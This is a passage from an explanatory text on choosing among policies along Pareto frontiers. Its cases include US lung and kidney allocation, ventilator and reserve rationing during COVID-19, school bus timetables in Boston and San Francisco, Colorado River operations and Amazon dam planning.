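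A constraint also implies a weight. In this example, the regional minimum has the same effect as doubling the priority of everyone in region 1, so an official who promises only that no region will lose has accepted a welfare weight of 2 for patients there. Region 1's patients then have priorities of 4 and 2, and region 2's have 2 and 1, so region 1's low-benefit patients tie with region 2's high-benefit patients. A lottery when patients register can settle the tie by placing about 46 percent of that region 1 group above the region 2 group and the rest below.

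Okada also fitted a simpler version to 2023 data on American kidney transplants. Compared with eleven separate regional lists, a single list that gave every patient the same chance increased transplants by 2.58 percent, but four regions were worse off. The constrained rule achieved the same increase without making any region worse off. The model treats all kidneys as interchangeable and assumes a single rate of compatibility, and the United States no longer uses fixed regions, so the figures are illustrative rather than a forecast.

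The constraint protects regions but leaves patients unequal. Someone in a region with many donors keeps a better chance of getting a kidney than someone elsewhere, purely because of where they registered. This may be reasonable if regions can leave the system or block it politically, but it is harder to justify if they can't. The guarantee also applies only to long-run averages, so a region that gives up an organ today may wait a long time for one in return.

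### Points for ventilators

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals expected to run out of ventilators. Most American states with rationing guidelines planned to rank patients by points. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, describe a widely used version, in which the lowest total goes first:

| Points | SOFA score (failure of six organ systems) | Other illnesses | Age |
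|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 6 | None | 12–40 |
| 2 | 6–9 | Minor | 41–60 |
| 3 | 10–12 | Major | 61–74 |
| 4 | Above 12 | Severe, with death likely within a year | Over 74 |

The first column of criteria represents saving the most lives, the second saving the most years of life, and the third giving everyone a chance to live through life's stages. A 35-year-old with a SOFA score of 11 and a minor illness gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. A 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 7 and no other illness gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, so the two patients tie. Turning 61 adds as many points as a rise in the SOFA score from 9 to 10, though no medical fact makes those two changes equivalent.

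Some goals don't fit into a points score. Points depend on one patient's characteristics, so they can't guarantee a hard-hit neighborhood a certain share of the supply. Massachusetts scored children on a separate scale because the adult measures are unreliable for them, but then ranked children and adults on one list, which meant comparing scores from two scales.

Whether to give health workers priority was especially difficult to decide. Many ethicists support it because these workers take risks for others and can save more lives if they recover. But planners in New York and Minnesota had rejected it before the pandemic because they feared that key workers would use every ventilator in some places. A small points bonus would have been milder than absolute priority, but it still couldn't guarantee how many ventilators would remain for other patients.

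Other states left the problem to doctors. In April 2020, Massachusetts published exact points for survival but did not specify how much "heightened priority" vital workers should get. Its October revision dropped the phrase. Arizona listed several factors that could break ties, including being a child, pregnant, a health worker or the only caretaker of a dependent, but did not explain what to do when these conflicted.

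### Reserving part of the supply

Pathak and colleagues propose a reserve system, in which planners divide the supply into categories and choose the number of units and the priority order for each. A hospital could give health workers priority for some ventilators and allocate the rest by medical need alone, without having to decide how many SOFA points a nurse's job is worth.

The researchers set three basic requirements. Only eligible people may receive a unit from a category, no unit may go unused while an eligible person goes without, and nobody may lose a unit to someone with lower priority in the same category. The hospital can also publish a cutoff for each category, meaning the lowest-priority person who received a unit, so patients can check whether the hospital followed the rule.

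The order in which a hospital fills the categories can matter as much as their size. *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case with 100 intensive care beds and 200 patients who need one, of whom 80 are essential workers. Each patient's score measures how much harm a bed would prevent, and the scores have the same distribution among essential workers as among the other patients.

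| Rule | Beds for essential workers | Beds for others |
|---|---|---|
| No priority for workers | 40 | 60 |
| Absolute priority for workers | 80 | 20 |
| 20 beds reserved for workers, open beds filled first | 52 | 48 |
| 20 beds reserved for workers, reserved beds filled first | 40 | 60 |

If the hospital fills the 80 open beds first, workers get their usual 40 percent of them, which is 32, plus all 20 reserved beds, for a total of 52. If it fills the reserved beds first, the 20 highest-scoring workers take them. The next 30 open beds go to other patients, who have the highest remaining scores, and workers get 20 of the last 50. Workers end up with 40 beds, the same number they would have had without a reserve.

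Filling the reserved beds first creates a minimum, which has no effect if the group would have reached it anyway. Filling them last gives the group a boost. For vaccines, Massachusetts planned a boost of 20 percent for hard-hit areas, while Connecticut set a minimum of 25 percent for vulnerable communities. An agency that announces a 20 percent reserve but not the order has not specified who gets 12 of the beds in the example.

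Reserves were in use before the pandemic. Since 2014, for instance, the best 20 percent of American donor kidneys have gone first to the patients with the highest expected benefit. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Massachusetts did not adopt the proposal for ventilators, but over the next year authorities used reserves for vaccines, antivirals and antibody treatments. More than a dozen states and local jurisdictions adopted them early in the vaccine rollout. The economists who proposed the idea advised some of these efforts and cite its rapid spread as evidence of its merits. The spread is good evidence that officials found reserves a useful compromise, but it doesn't show that patients did better under them.

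A reserve still trades one goal against another, and the exchange rate depends on the number of applicants. Suppose the scores in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the hospital fills the open beds first, an essential worker needs a score of about 35 to get a bed and anyone else needs about 60, so the reserve acts like a 25-point bonus. If only 20 of the 200 patients were essential workers, all 20 would get beds, even if treating them would prevent little harm. Others would need about 56, assuming the hospital gave them any reserved beds that workers didn't use.

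Unlike a reserve, a points bonus fixes the exchange rate between goals and lets the number of beds each group gets vary. It suits a hospital that knows how much extra harm it will accept to favor a worker. A reserve is better when the hospital can't agree on that rate but can agree on how much of the supply each group should be able to count on.

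## Computing the Pareto frontier, with US lung allocation as the case

Anyone can find the Pareto frontier among four ambulance plans by comparing them in pairs and crossing out the dominated ones. The committee that designed the composite allocation score for donor lungs had to set six weights, and there are about 97 million ways to divide 100 whole percentage points among them. The committee also couldn't work out the results of any one choice by hand, because each transplant changes who is still waiting when the next donor arrives.

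The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyzes American transplant data for the federal government, has a simulator for this purpose. It replays the arrival of past donors and patients, ranks the patients under a proposed rule, and predicts which offers hospitals will accept and how long patients will live. The simulator is slow, so committees used to try a few policies, discuss the results and try a few more. The last redesign of kidney allocation took about a decade and involved simulating well over 30 policies.

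### From a slow simulator to a curve

A team drawn mainly from MIT and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that ran the OPTN, developed a faster method for lungs. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe it in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*:

1. Draw 10,000 sets of weights at random. Run each set through the simulator 20 times, because chance affects the results, and average them. Each run covered two years and 6,546 candidates, using data from 2009 to 2011.
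2. For each of 47 outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list or the median distance an organ travels, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the weights.
3. Have software find the weights with the best predicted result on one outcome, while keeping other outcomes within chosen limits.
4. Run those weights through the real simulator, in case the formulas were wrong.
5. Change one of the limits and repeat steps 3 and 4. Each limit gives one point on the frontier.

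If x is a set of weights and B_i(x) is the simulator's result for outcome i, the problem in step 3 is

minimize B_j(x), subject to B_i(x) ≤ b_i for every other outcome i,

where each b_i is a limit. The software solves it with the fitted formulas in place of B, which takes seconds. If no set of weights can meet all the limits, it can look for the set that misses them by the least.

Each fitted formula combines several straight lines. A made-up example with one weight, p percent on placement efficiency, might predict deaths as the larger of 395 + p and 365 + 4p. Each extra point of weight then adds one predicted death below 10 percent and four above it. The team tested its formulas on 1,000 sets of weights not used in fitting. On average, the formulas explained 96 percent of the variation in an outcome. The typical error for waiting-list deaths was 12, and the sampled policies ranged from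 399 to 847 deaths. The number of transplants varied only from 3,414 to 3,496, so the weights mostly affected who received lungs rather than how many people did.

The weights multiply a candidate's attributes, whereas the curve shows results for the whole country. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that the curve makes the debate easier because people can discuss how many deaths or how much travel they would accept instead of how many points a mile should be worth.

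### What the lung frontier showed

The committee wanted to know how much weight to put on placement efficiency. The team minimized deaths on the waiting list under a series of limits on the median distance that organs travel. It also required a weight of 20 percent for children, equal weights for survival before and after a transplant, and no increase in the gaps in transplant rates between blood types or between height groups.

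As the distance limit rose, the best policies put less weight on placement efficiency. More organs went to sicker patients farther away, and fewer people died waiting. The improvement slowed once the weight had fallen to about 10 percent, where organs traveled a median of about 175 nautical miles. It slowed near the same weight when the team replaced distance with transport cost or with the share of organs that would go by plane. At a weight of 10 percent, the simulator predicted about 118 fewer deaths over two years than under the existing rules, a drop of about 20 percent.

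This slowing is an example of diminishing returns, where each further sacrifice of one goal gains less of the other. In the YouTube data that Rolf and colleagues studied, starting from the policy with the most user engagement, giving up 0.1 percent of engagement raised average video quality by 1.1 percent. Much farther along the curve, giving up 5.2 percent raised quality by only 0.3 percent. Rolf and colleagues also prove that when a policy selects people or items by scores like these, the returns can never increase along the frontier. Analysts should therefore expect diminishing returns, and the useful information is how fast the exchange rate changes.

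To find the worst case for children, the team set a minimum weight for being under 18, then had the software choose the other weights to make the transplant rate for children under 12 as low as possible. If that rate was acceptable, the committee could choose the other weights without worrying about young children. A weight of about 10 percent guaranteed them at least their existing transplant rate, and the guaranteed rate leveled off at a weight of 15 to 20 percent. For ages 12 to 17, a weight of 2 percent was enough to exceed the existing rate. An earlier informal analysis had suggested that children needed a weight of 30 percent.

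The committee gave 25 percent of the weight to survival before a transplant, 25 percent to survival after it, 20 percent to children, 15 percent to biology that makes a match hard to find, 10 percent to placement efficiency, and 5 percent to past living donors. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023) reports that the committee chose weights that the paper's analysis had highlighted.

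### The official simulation

SRTR ran its own comparison before the committee decided. Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*, tested the old rules and six sets of weights with a newer simulator and patients from 2018 and 2019. They ran each policy ten times. The table gives average deaths on the waiting list over two years, with the lowest and highest run in parentheses:

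| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths with equal weights on survival before and after transplant | Deaths with twice the weight on survival before | Median miles with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 (419–449) | Not applicable | 195 |
| 10% | 260 (251–270) | 231 (220–240) | 353 |
| 15% | 269 (253–284) | 236 (221–249) | 283 |
| 20% | 280 (269–293) | 247 (239–254) | 236 |

The policy the committee chose, with equal weights and 10 percent on placement efficiency, had 175 fewer deaths than the old rules, a drop of 40 percent. That is twice the percentage drop in the MIT team's simulation, which used a different group of patients.

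The table strongly supports replacing the old rules, because every alternative had at least 155 fewer deaths. The support for 10 percent over 15 percent is much weaker. The difference is nine deaths in two years, and Wey and colleagues generally treat two results as similar when their ranges overlap. By that test, even the results for 10 and 20 percent are similar, though their ranges barely overlap. Nine is also only a rough estimate of the additional deaths from OPTN's later decision to raise the weight to 15 percent, because the distance scale changed at the same time.

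Papalexopoulos and colleagues say the official runs confirmed their finding of diminishing returns, and the averages fit that pattern. Lowering the weight from 20 to 15 percent prevented 11 deaths and added 47 miles, while lowering it from 15 to 10 percent prevented nine deaths and added 70 miles. But none of the six options had a weight below 10 percent, so this comparison could not show whether the curve bends at 10 percent or somewhere lower.

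The same 10 percent weight also led to a median distance of about 175 miles in one simulation and 353 in the other. If a committee had adopted the first simulation's distance as a limit, rather than its weight, the policy would have been very different.

### Projections and results since March 2023

The new score took effect on March 9, 2023. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compares the twelve months after that date with the twelve months before it. It gives rates per 100 patient-years, which is equivalent to 100 people waiting for a year or 200 people waiting for six months. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported the change in distance in *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* and the survival result in *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution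 policy*.

| Result | Official projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | Down 40% | Down 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years (including patients removed as too sick) |
| Transplant rate | Down about 10% | Up 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years |
| Median distance | From 195 to 353 miles | From 192 to 385 miles |
| Transplant rate for children | Up considerably, especially at ages 12 to 17 | Similar under 12, slightly up at 12 to 17 |
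| Survival after a transplant | Similar after two years | The same after six months |
| Transplant rate for blood type O | Up considerably | Slightly down until OPTN changed the score |

The actual fall in deaths lies between the two projections of 20 and 40 percent, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm either. A simulation applies the old and new rules to the same donors, while the real comparison is between different years. The United States set a record in 2024 with 3,375 adult and 29 pediatric lung transplants, according to SRTR, and the number of donors was growing. More lungs would probably have reduced deaths under the old rules too. Hospitals may also have changed which offers they accept, a change the simulator leaves out.

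The most serious error was that the modeling behind the policy failed to screen out incompatible blood types. Patients with type O blood generally need lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. In the policy's first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. HRSA's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports a drop from 646 to 601 over six months.

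OPTN changed the points for blood type on September 27, 2023, and Weiss and Hawkins found that the type O transplant rate then returned to about its earlier level. OPTN's *Lung Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) reported that type O patients had lower waiting-list mortality and a higher transplant rate by 2025 than before the new score, but that patients with other blood types had gained more. An earlier OPTN summary (2025) noted that about 14.5 percent of type O donor organs were going to patients with other blood types. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) still lists type O patients among those with unequal access.

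The spread between the ten official runs did not reveal this problem, because every run contained the same mistake. The MIT team's constraint on blood-type gaps couldn't guarantee protection either, because software can enforce a limit only on the results its simulator predicts.

### Why a bend is not a neutral answer

A bend in the curve can look like an objective place to stop, but its position depends partly on how an analyst draws the chart. Suppose a made-up policy leads to 400 + 10,000/m deaths, where m is the median distance in miles:

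| Median miles | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 450 | 433 | 425 | 411 |

One way to locate a bend is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and choose the point farthest below it. That point is at 200 miles if the chart runs from 100 to 400 miles, but at 300 if it runs from 100 to 900. Extending the chart therefore shifts the recommendation to a policy with 17 fewer deaths, even though nothing about transplants has changed. People who judge the bend by eye have the further problem that stretching either axis makes the curve look steeper or flatter.

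The choice of what to measure can matter even more. In the official simulation, the new score greatly increased the median distance but reduced the share of organs that would probably need a flight, which was 81 percent under the old rules. The old rules ignored differences in distance within 250 miles, whereas the new score sends more lungs to patients within 50 miles and to very sick patients over 1,000 miles away. A committee that cared only about deaths and the number of flights would have seen no tradeoff in replacing the old rules, while one that cared about median distance would have seen a large one.

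Constraints on a tradeoff curve can hide options that do better on the goal it measures. The MIT team's curve for placement efficiency gave equal weight to survival before and after a transplant, as the committee had asked. According to the official simulation, with a 10 percent weight on placement efficiency, doubling the relative weight on survival before a transplant would have prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list. That is about three times the difference in deaths between a 10 and a 15 percent weight on placement efficiency, and the ranges don't overlap. OPTN's *Lung Committee Meeting Summary* (2021) records that this combination reduced deaths the most, so the committee had this information.

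Equal weights may still have been the better choice. They give more priority to patients who are likely to live long after the operation, and the score counts survival for five years. But the simulation covered only the first two years after transplant, when death rates were similar under both options, so it could not show whether the longer-term benefit was worth 29 deaths.

Even if everyone agrees where the curve bends, the bend shows only where the exchange rate changes. On the made-up curve, preventing one more death adds about 4 miles to the median distance at 200 miles and about 16 miles at 400. Someone who would accept 16 miles to prevent a death should choose 400, wherever the bend is. To decide whether that exchange rate is reasonable, officials would need to know how much money and surgeons' time the extra distance takes and how many organs it damages.

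The lung committee also had a reason for 10 percent that did not depend on the bend. Slides by its chair, Erika Lease, in Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), report that a weight of 10 percent led to the smallest regional differences in transplant rates. Reducing those differences is a separate goal, and people can debate how much it should count.

### Error in the frontier itself

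A search for the best policy tends to pick policies whose predicted results are too optimistic. Suppose ten policies would each lead to 450 deaths, and the fitted formula is equally likely to predict 12 too many or 12 too few for each. Software that picks the lowest prediction will almost always report 438. The MIT team guarded against this by running each chosen policy through the simulator again, which would correct the figure in this example to about 450. This check can't recover a better policy that the formula wrongly rejected, so the real frontier may be somewhat better than the curve.

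Prediction errors can also lead the software to accept a policy that breaks a limit. Papalexopoulos and colleagues suggest a safety margin. For example, if the limit is 175 miles and the formula is typically off by 12 miles, the software could accept only policies with a predicted distance of 163 miles or less.

Rolf and colleagues study errors in the scores of individual people or items. An agency that has to rely on imperfect predictions can't reach the frontier that perfect information would allow. If the agency puts a weight of α on welfare and 1 − α on profit, its average loss per person on the combined score is at most

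(1 − α) × average error in predicted profit + α × average error in predicted welfare.

With equal weights and average errors of 2 for profit and 6 for welfare, the loss is at most 4. Welfare is often harder to predict than profit, so this bound can rise as an agency puts more weight on welfare.

In one test, models chose which abalone, a kind of shellfish, to harvest for profit while protecting the species' environment. Models trained on 33 animals produced a useful range of tradeoffs. With only 16 animals, the predictions were so poor that putting any weight on sustainability made the harvest less sustainable. So if an agency measures a goal badly enough, giving that goal more weight can harm it.

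An estimated frontier can also be too pessimistic. When Rolf and colleagues checked their YouTube curve against 541 hand-labeled videos, the policies did better than predicted. The test was easy because the model that scored the videos had been trained on the same labels.

### Choosing the fairest policy when the frontier is uncertain

Sampling error becomes more important when an agency uses the frontier to exclude policies. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) consider an agency that wants the fairest of the efficient policies, those on the Pareto frontier between the benefits to two groups, such as women and men. This agency puts efficiency before fairness, whereas Bian and colleagues did the reverse.

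For many values of α between 0 and 1, the method estimates the highest possible value of

α × average benefit to women + (1 − α) × average benefit to men.

A policy remains a candidate if it comes within a small margin of the highest value for at least one α. The agency then picks the candidate that is least unfair by its chosen measure.

The margin allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If the best policy has an estimated value of 50 and another has 49, and either estimate could be off by 2, the second policy may be better. Viviano and Bradic prove that a large enough margin will very probably include every truly efficient policy. The margin can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. A wide margin also admits some inefficient policies, and the agency may choose one of them because it looks fairest.

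They applied the method to 335 applicants, 26 percent of them women, for a student entrepreneurship program with at most 150 places. They measured success by whether applicants later worked in their startup. In one version, the policy with the highest overall benefit had estimated success rates of 37.6 percent for women and 27.2 percent for men. The efficient policy with the smallest gap in admission rates had estimated success rates of 43.3 percent for women and 20.8 percent for men.

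Viviano and Bradic's method produces a weight for each group without anyone having to choose it. They see not having to choose as an advantage, since any specific number would be hard to justify to the public. The fairer policy corresponds to an α of 0.924 for women, who were about a quarter of the applicants. Per person, this means a benefit to a woman counts about 34 times as much as the same benefit to a man, though other weights might lead to the same policy. An agency should calculate this ratio before it adopts a definition of fairness.

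The sample is also small for such a choice, with only about 87 women. A simple success rate for a group that size has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The application used a margin close to zero, so a different sample of students could easily have changed which policies counted as efficient.

### What to show with the curve

An analyst should first show how well the simulator reproduces past results. Cleveland Clinic's *New transplant simulation model framework addresses limitations of current models* describes a newer lung simulator, COMET-Lung. Researchers ran it 1,000 times and compared the output with real results from 2018 and 2019. The median run had 0.162 deaths and 1.25 transplants per year of waiting, against actual figures of 0.170 and 1.26. The simulator was less accurate for distance, with a median of 202 miles against 165. The researchers also compared transplants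 by blood type, a check that might have caught the error in the 2023 policy.

Officials who have to choose from the curve should also see:

- The range of results for each option across repeated runs, with a separate estimate of the error in any formula that replaces the simulator.
- The difference between neighboring options in runs that use the same donors and patients. Two overlapping ranges can hide a small difference that appears in every run.
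- Any option that is slightly behind the frontier but close enough that it might belong on it.
- New versions of the curve with each constraint relaxed in turn and with other reasonable measures on the axes.
- Results for every group that the policy could harm, including groups that no constraint protects.
- A list of assumptions that all the runs share, such as hospitals accepting the same kinds of offers as before, and an estimate of how the results would change if each one were wrong.

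## Presenting the options to those who must choose: cases from infrastructure

Officials have more to understand and argue about when they see a Pareto frontier instead of a single recommended plan. School districts and water agencies have tried both approaches in public.

### School start times in Boston and San Francisco

A school district can save money by staggering start times, because one bus can then serve several schools. It may also want teenagers to sleep later and young children to get home before dark. Boston had wanted to change its timetable for decades but couldn't calculate how a given change would affect bus costs. In 2017, researchers at MIT built an algorithm that could. It explored the best available tradeoffs among several goals that came from community feedback, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. In *What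 the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito lists the main goals as more sleep for teenagers, earlier dismissal for young children, support for special education, lower costs and greater equity between families.

Route Fifty (2019) reported that the School Committee voted on one timetable, which would have changed start times at 85 percent of schools. The committee approved it unanimously in December 2017, but the district shelved it two weeks later, after protests.

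Accounts of the protests differ. Ito, who had publicly criticized the plan before meeting the researchers, later concluded that parents hadn't known what the algorithm was optimizing for. The researchers had shown him a photograph of protesters, nearly all of them white, in a city where white families make up about 15 percent of the public school population. But the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* carries similar complaints from the Boston Education Justice Alliance, which objected to the lack of transparency and to 7:15 starts for children as young as four, so some of the opposition had little to do with protecting privilege. In September 2018, nine months after the vote, the *Boston Globe* published an interactive article that let readers change the priorities and see the tradeoffs.

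Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. Their *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes software that policymakers could use without waiting for the researchers. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* explains how it worked:

1. The team replaced Boston's detailed bus routing with a rough estimate of transport costs. The software could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.
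2. The team narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that wouldn't greatly increase bus costs.
3. Policymakers ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add constraints, and the spreadsheet returned the best timetables that met them.

The speed matters because people often discover what they want by rejecting a proposal. In a two-hour meeting, officials could try four timetables if each takes 30 minutes, or 240 if each takes 30 seconds.

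The district contacted the team in December 2020 and had its new timetable by April 2021. The timetable replaced as many as 18 start times with three, changed the schedules of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff surveyed the next year approved. Their approval was mild and varied between groups. Georgia Tech (2023) analyzed 6,304 survey responses and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, with 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

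In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) argue that Boston failed because stakeholders felt excluded. That is plausible, but Martin worked on both projects, and the cities differed in other ways. A new California law required later starts, so San Francisco couldn't keep its old timetable, whereas protesters in Boston could get theirs back. San Francisco's schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, which gave the district a chance to start over. The comparison is better evidence that the spreadsheet helped officials find a workable plan than that it made parents accept one.

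### The Colorado River after 2026

About 40 million people depend on the Colorado River, and the rules for sharing its water in dry years were due to expire at the end of 2026. The federal agency that manages the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, put a planning tool online so that anyone could design an operating strategy and simulate the results. The choice involves conflicting goals, such as delivering water to farms and cities, keeping enough in each reservoir, and maintaining flows in the river between them.

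According to slides by the Bureau of Reclamation (2024), the tool would show hundreds of strategies generated by optimization software alongside those that users designed themselves. Users could compare the strategies on each goal, then test how they performed across many possible futures. For example, the strategy that delivers the most water in an average year might drain Lake Mead in a long drought. The agency would then work with stakeholders to refine a few promising strategies.

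People entered more than 500 strategies between December 2023 and March 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports that these strategies informed the official alternatives but didn't count as formal input. (An EIS, or environmental impact statement, is the analysis that American law requires before a major federal decision.) The agency also held more than 60 meetings with states, tribes and others between March and October 2024.

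None of this produced an agreement among the seven states that share the river. In January 2026, the agency published a draft with five alternatives and no preferred one, to leave room for a deal. In July it added a sixth, which it preferred. This is a ten-year framework that sets broad limits, such as releasing between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, and leaves the detailed rules for later two-year periods. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Cohen (2026) reported the reactions under the headline *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*.

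The government adopted the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028 on August 21, 2026. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that both reservoirs had reached record lows by then.

One reason agreement was hard is that the states had to decide who would lose water. The July analysis modeled two ways of dividing a shortage. The first comes from a proposal by Arizona, California and Nevada for 2027 and 2028, and the second follows legal priority. For a shortage of 1.5 million acre-feet, they give these cuts:

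| | States' proposal | Legal priority |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Mexico (a modeling assumption) | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total is the same in both columns, so a chart of reservoir levels against total deliveries would put the two plans at the same point. Only a display with a separate measure for each state would show that California gives up 440,000 acre-feet under one plan and nothing under the other. The three states submitted their proposal in May, after access to the tool had ended. Displaying such a loss doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. The case doesn't prove that the tool was useless, since talks might have gone worse without it.

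### Dams in the Amazon

Researchers computed a frontier for Amazon dams after many of the decisions had already been made. *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (Flecker, Shi and colleagues, 2022) covers 158 dams that were operating or under construction and 351 that governments and companies had proposed. It compares electricity-generating capacity with five environmental goals: natural river flow, connected rivers, sediment transport, fish diversity and low greenhouse gas emissions. The 509 dams allow about 10^153 combinations, so the team used an algorithm that approximates the frontier with a guaranteed limit on its error.

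The algorithm also showed the losses from uncoordinated dam building. From 1914 to 2012, dams reduced the connectivity of the Amazon's rivers by less than 10 percent. Three huge dams completed between 2012 and 2016 then increased fragmentation by nearly 40 percent. With coordinated planning from the start, the region could have had up to four times as much hydropower for the same loss of connectivity.

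The fourfold figure is the most favorable one for planning. On the other four environmental goals, actual building came much closer to the frontier. The figure also considers only one goal, and a plan that is excellent for connectivity can be bad for sediment. Dams high in the Andes leave most of the river network connected, but Andean rivers carry most of the sediment that fertilizes floodplains downstream. A planner who cared about both would gain less than the figure suggests. About 60 percent of the proposed dams were in every optimal plan for some environmental goals and in none for others.

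The area that planners consider can matter as much as the goals. The team counted how many proposed dams appeared in at least half of the optimal plans for energy and sediment, first within one region and then across the whole basin:

| Region | Proposed dams | Often optimal within the region | Often optimal across the Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three western river basins | 114 | 36 | 21 |
| Tapajós basin, in the east | 144 | 70 | 142 |

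The Tapajós carries little sediment, so almost any dam there looks harmless next to one on a muddy Andean river. A planner who looks only at the Tapajós has to decide which of its dams are worse, while a planner who looks at the whole Amazon would favor nearly all of them. People who live along the Tapajós might reasonably object to the Amazon-wide comparison, because it makes their river the preferred place to build.

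The study advises governments, but it doesn't report any government decision based on the frontier. Carla Gomes, one of its leaders, said in Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022) that the model is an initial filter and can't replace fieldwork with traditional communities. The model also leaves out earthquake risk and the distance to electricity users, which could rule out some dams in Ecuador that otherwise look good.

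### Experiments on choosing from a curve

Researchers can't isolate the effect of a display from cases like these, because each involves one public, one set of officials and many other influences. They can do so with experiments, but few experiments have tested how people choose from a frontier.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues asked 136 Americans to choose a policy for giving people free rides to court in *Learning to Be Fair* (2021). Someone who misses a court date can be arrested. An office with a fixed budget can help more people appear by favoring those who live nearby, because their rides are cheaper. In data from a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, a policy that maximized appearances on a budget of $80,000 would have spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther away.

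The survey described an invented place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Participants saw a graphic that showed, for each of several policies, the share of rides that would go to Black clients and the number of people who would appear in court. A large majority accepted fewer appearances to give more rides to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose, on average, to give Black clients about half the rides, but individual answers varied widely within each party.

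Those answers suggest that ordinary people can choose from a tradeoff curve, and that many reject both extremes. They don't show that the graphic changed anyone's choice, since the researchers didn't compare it with a single recommendation or a written description. Half the residents were Black, so some participants may have chosen half the rides because it matched that share, without thinking much about how many appearances would be lost.

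Drossman and colleagues tested a different kind of display, a chatbot that proposes one timetable at a time and revises it after each reply. They used a simplified version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Language models played principals, parents and other stakeholders. Each was given a hidden formula for scoring timetables, so the researchers could check whether a conversation ended with the highest-scoring one. This happened in 65 percent of conversations, compared with 17 percent when the simulated stakeholder had to describe all its preferences in a single message.

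The experiment supports San Francisco's approach of letting people react to proposals, but only indirectly, because real parents get tired, misunderstand numbers and change their minds in ways that a language model with a fixed formula may not. Drossman and colleagues also found that purpose-built chatbots did better than general ones, which sometimes wrote faulty code without any sign of an error. The gap narrowed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the newest model they tested, so it may be even smaller with current models.

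### More goals and options than people can compare

A frontier with two goals fits on a chart, and one with three can still fit with some effort. As planners add goals, fewer options dominate others, so the frontier removes less from the list. Suppose two plans are drawn at random and their results on different goals are unrelated. With k goals, the chance that one plan dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)^k.

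That is 50 percent with two goals but only about 3 percent with six, the number of goals in the Amazon study. Most of the original plans may then remain, leaving officials hardly closer to a decision.

One remedy is to set a fixed level for the goal people agree on most. When Flecker and colleagues set total capacity at 80 gigawatts, only about 30 optimal plans remained. They drew these on a parallel coordinate plot, with one vertical axis for each goal and one line for each plan. A line that is high on the fish axis and low on the sediment axis shows at a glance what that plan sacrifices. They also built an interactive version because people can't picture a six-dimensional frontier.

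Another remedy is to bundle related goals, as Flecker and colleagues suggest for services that rivers provide together. A "river health" index that combines fish and sediment, for example, simplifies the chart but hides the tradeoff between them, so officials should be able to see each part separately.

Letting people add constraints can also shrink a list of options quickly, as it did in San Francisco, but sometimes no option meets them all. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a study of school zones in the same city, found that imposing everyone's ideal constraints often left no feasible map. The software then has to help people find a constraint they can relax. For example, it might show that no map keeps every child within a mile of school, but that several do if the limit rises to 1.2 miles.

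People may also anchor on the first option they see, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed some participants the policies in ascending order and others in descending order. Randomizing the order balances this effect across a large sample, but it can't help a board whose members all see the same slide. An analyst could give board members different orders and ask each to write down a choice before the discussion starts.

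The existing policy is an especially strong anchor because people know what they would lose by changing it. Planners should show its results next to those of the other options, and they have to define it carefully. Federal officials had to include a "no action" alternative for the Colorado River. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* explains that this meant returning to the practices used before 2007, though a reader could easily have taken it to mean continuing the current rules.

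### The power to trim the menu

Someone has to reduce thousands of options to a number that a board can discuss, and that person can influence the decision without recommending anything. Suppose a second county has five ambulance plans on its frontier:

| Plan | Deaths averted in town | Deaths averted in the countryside |
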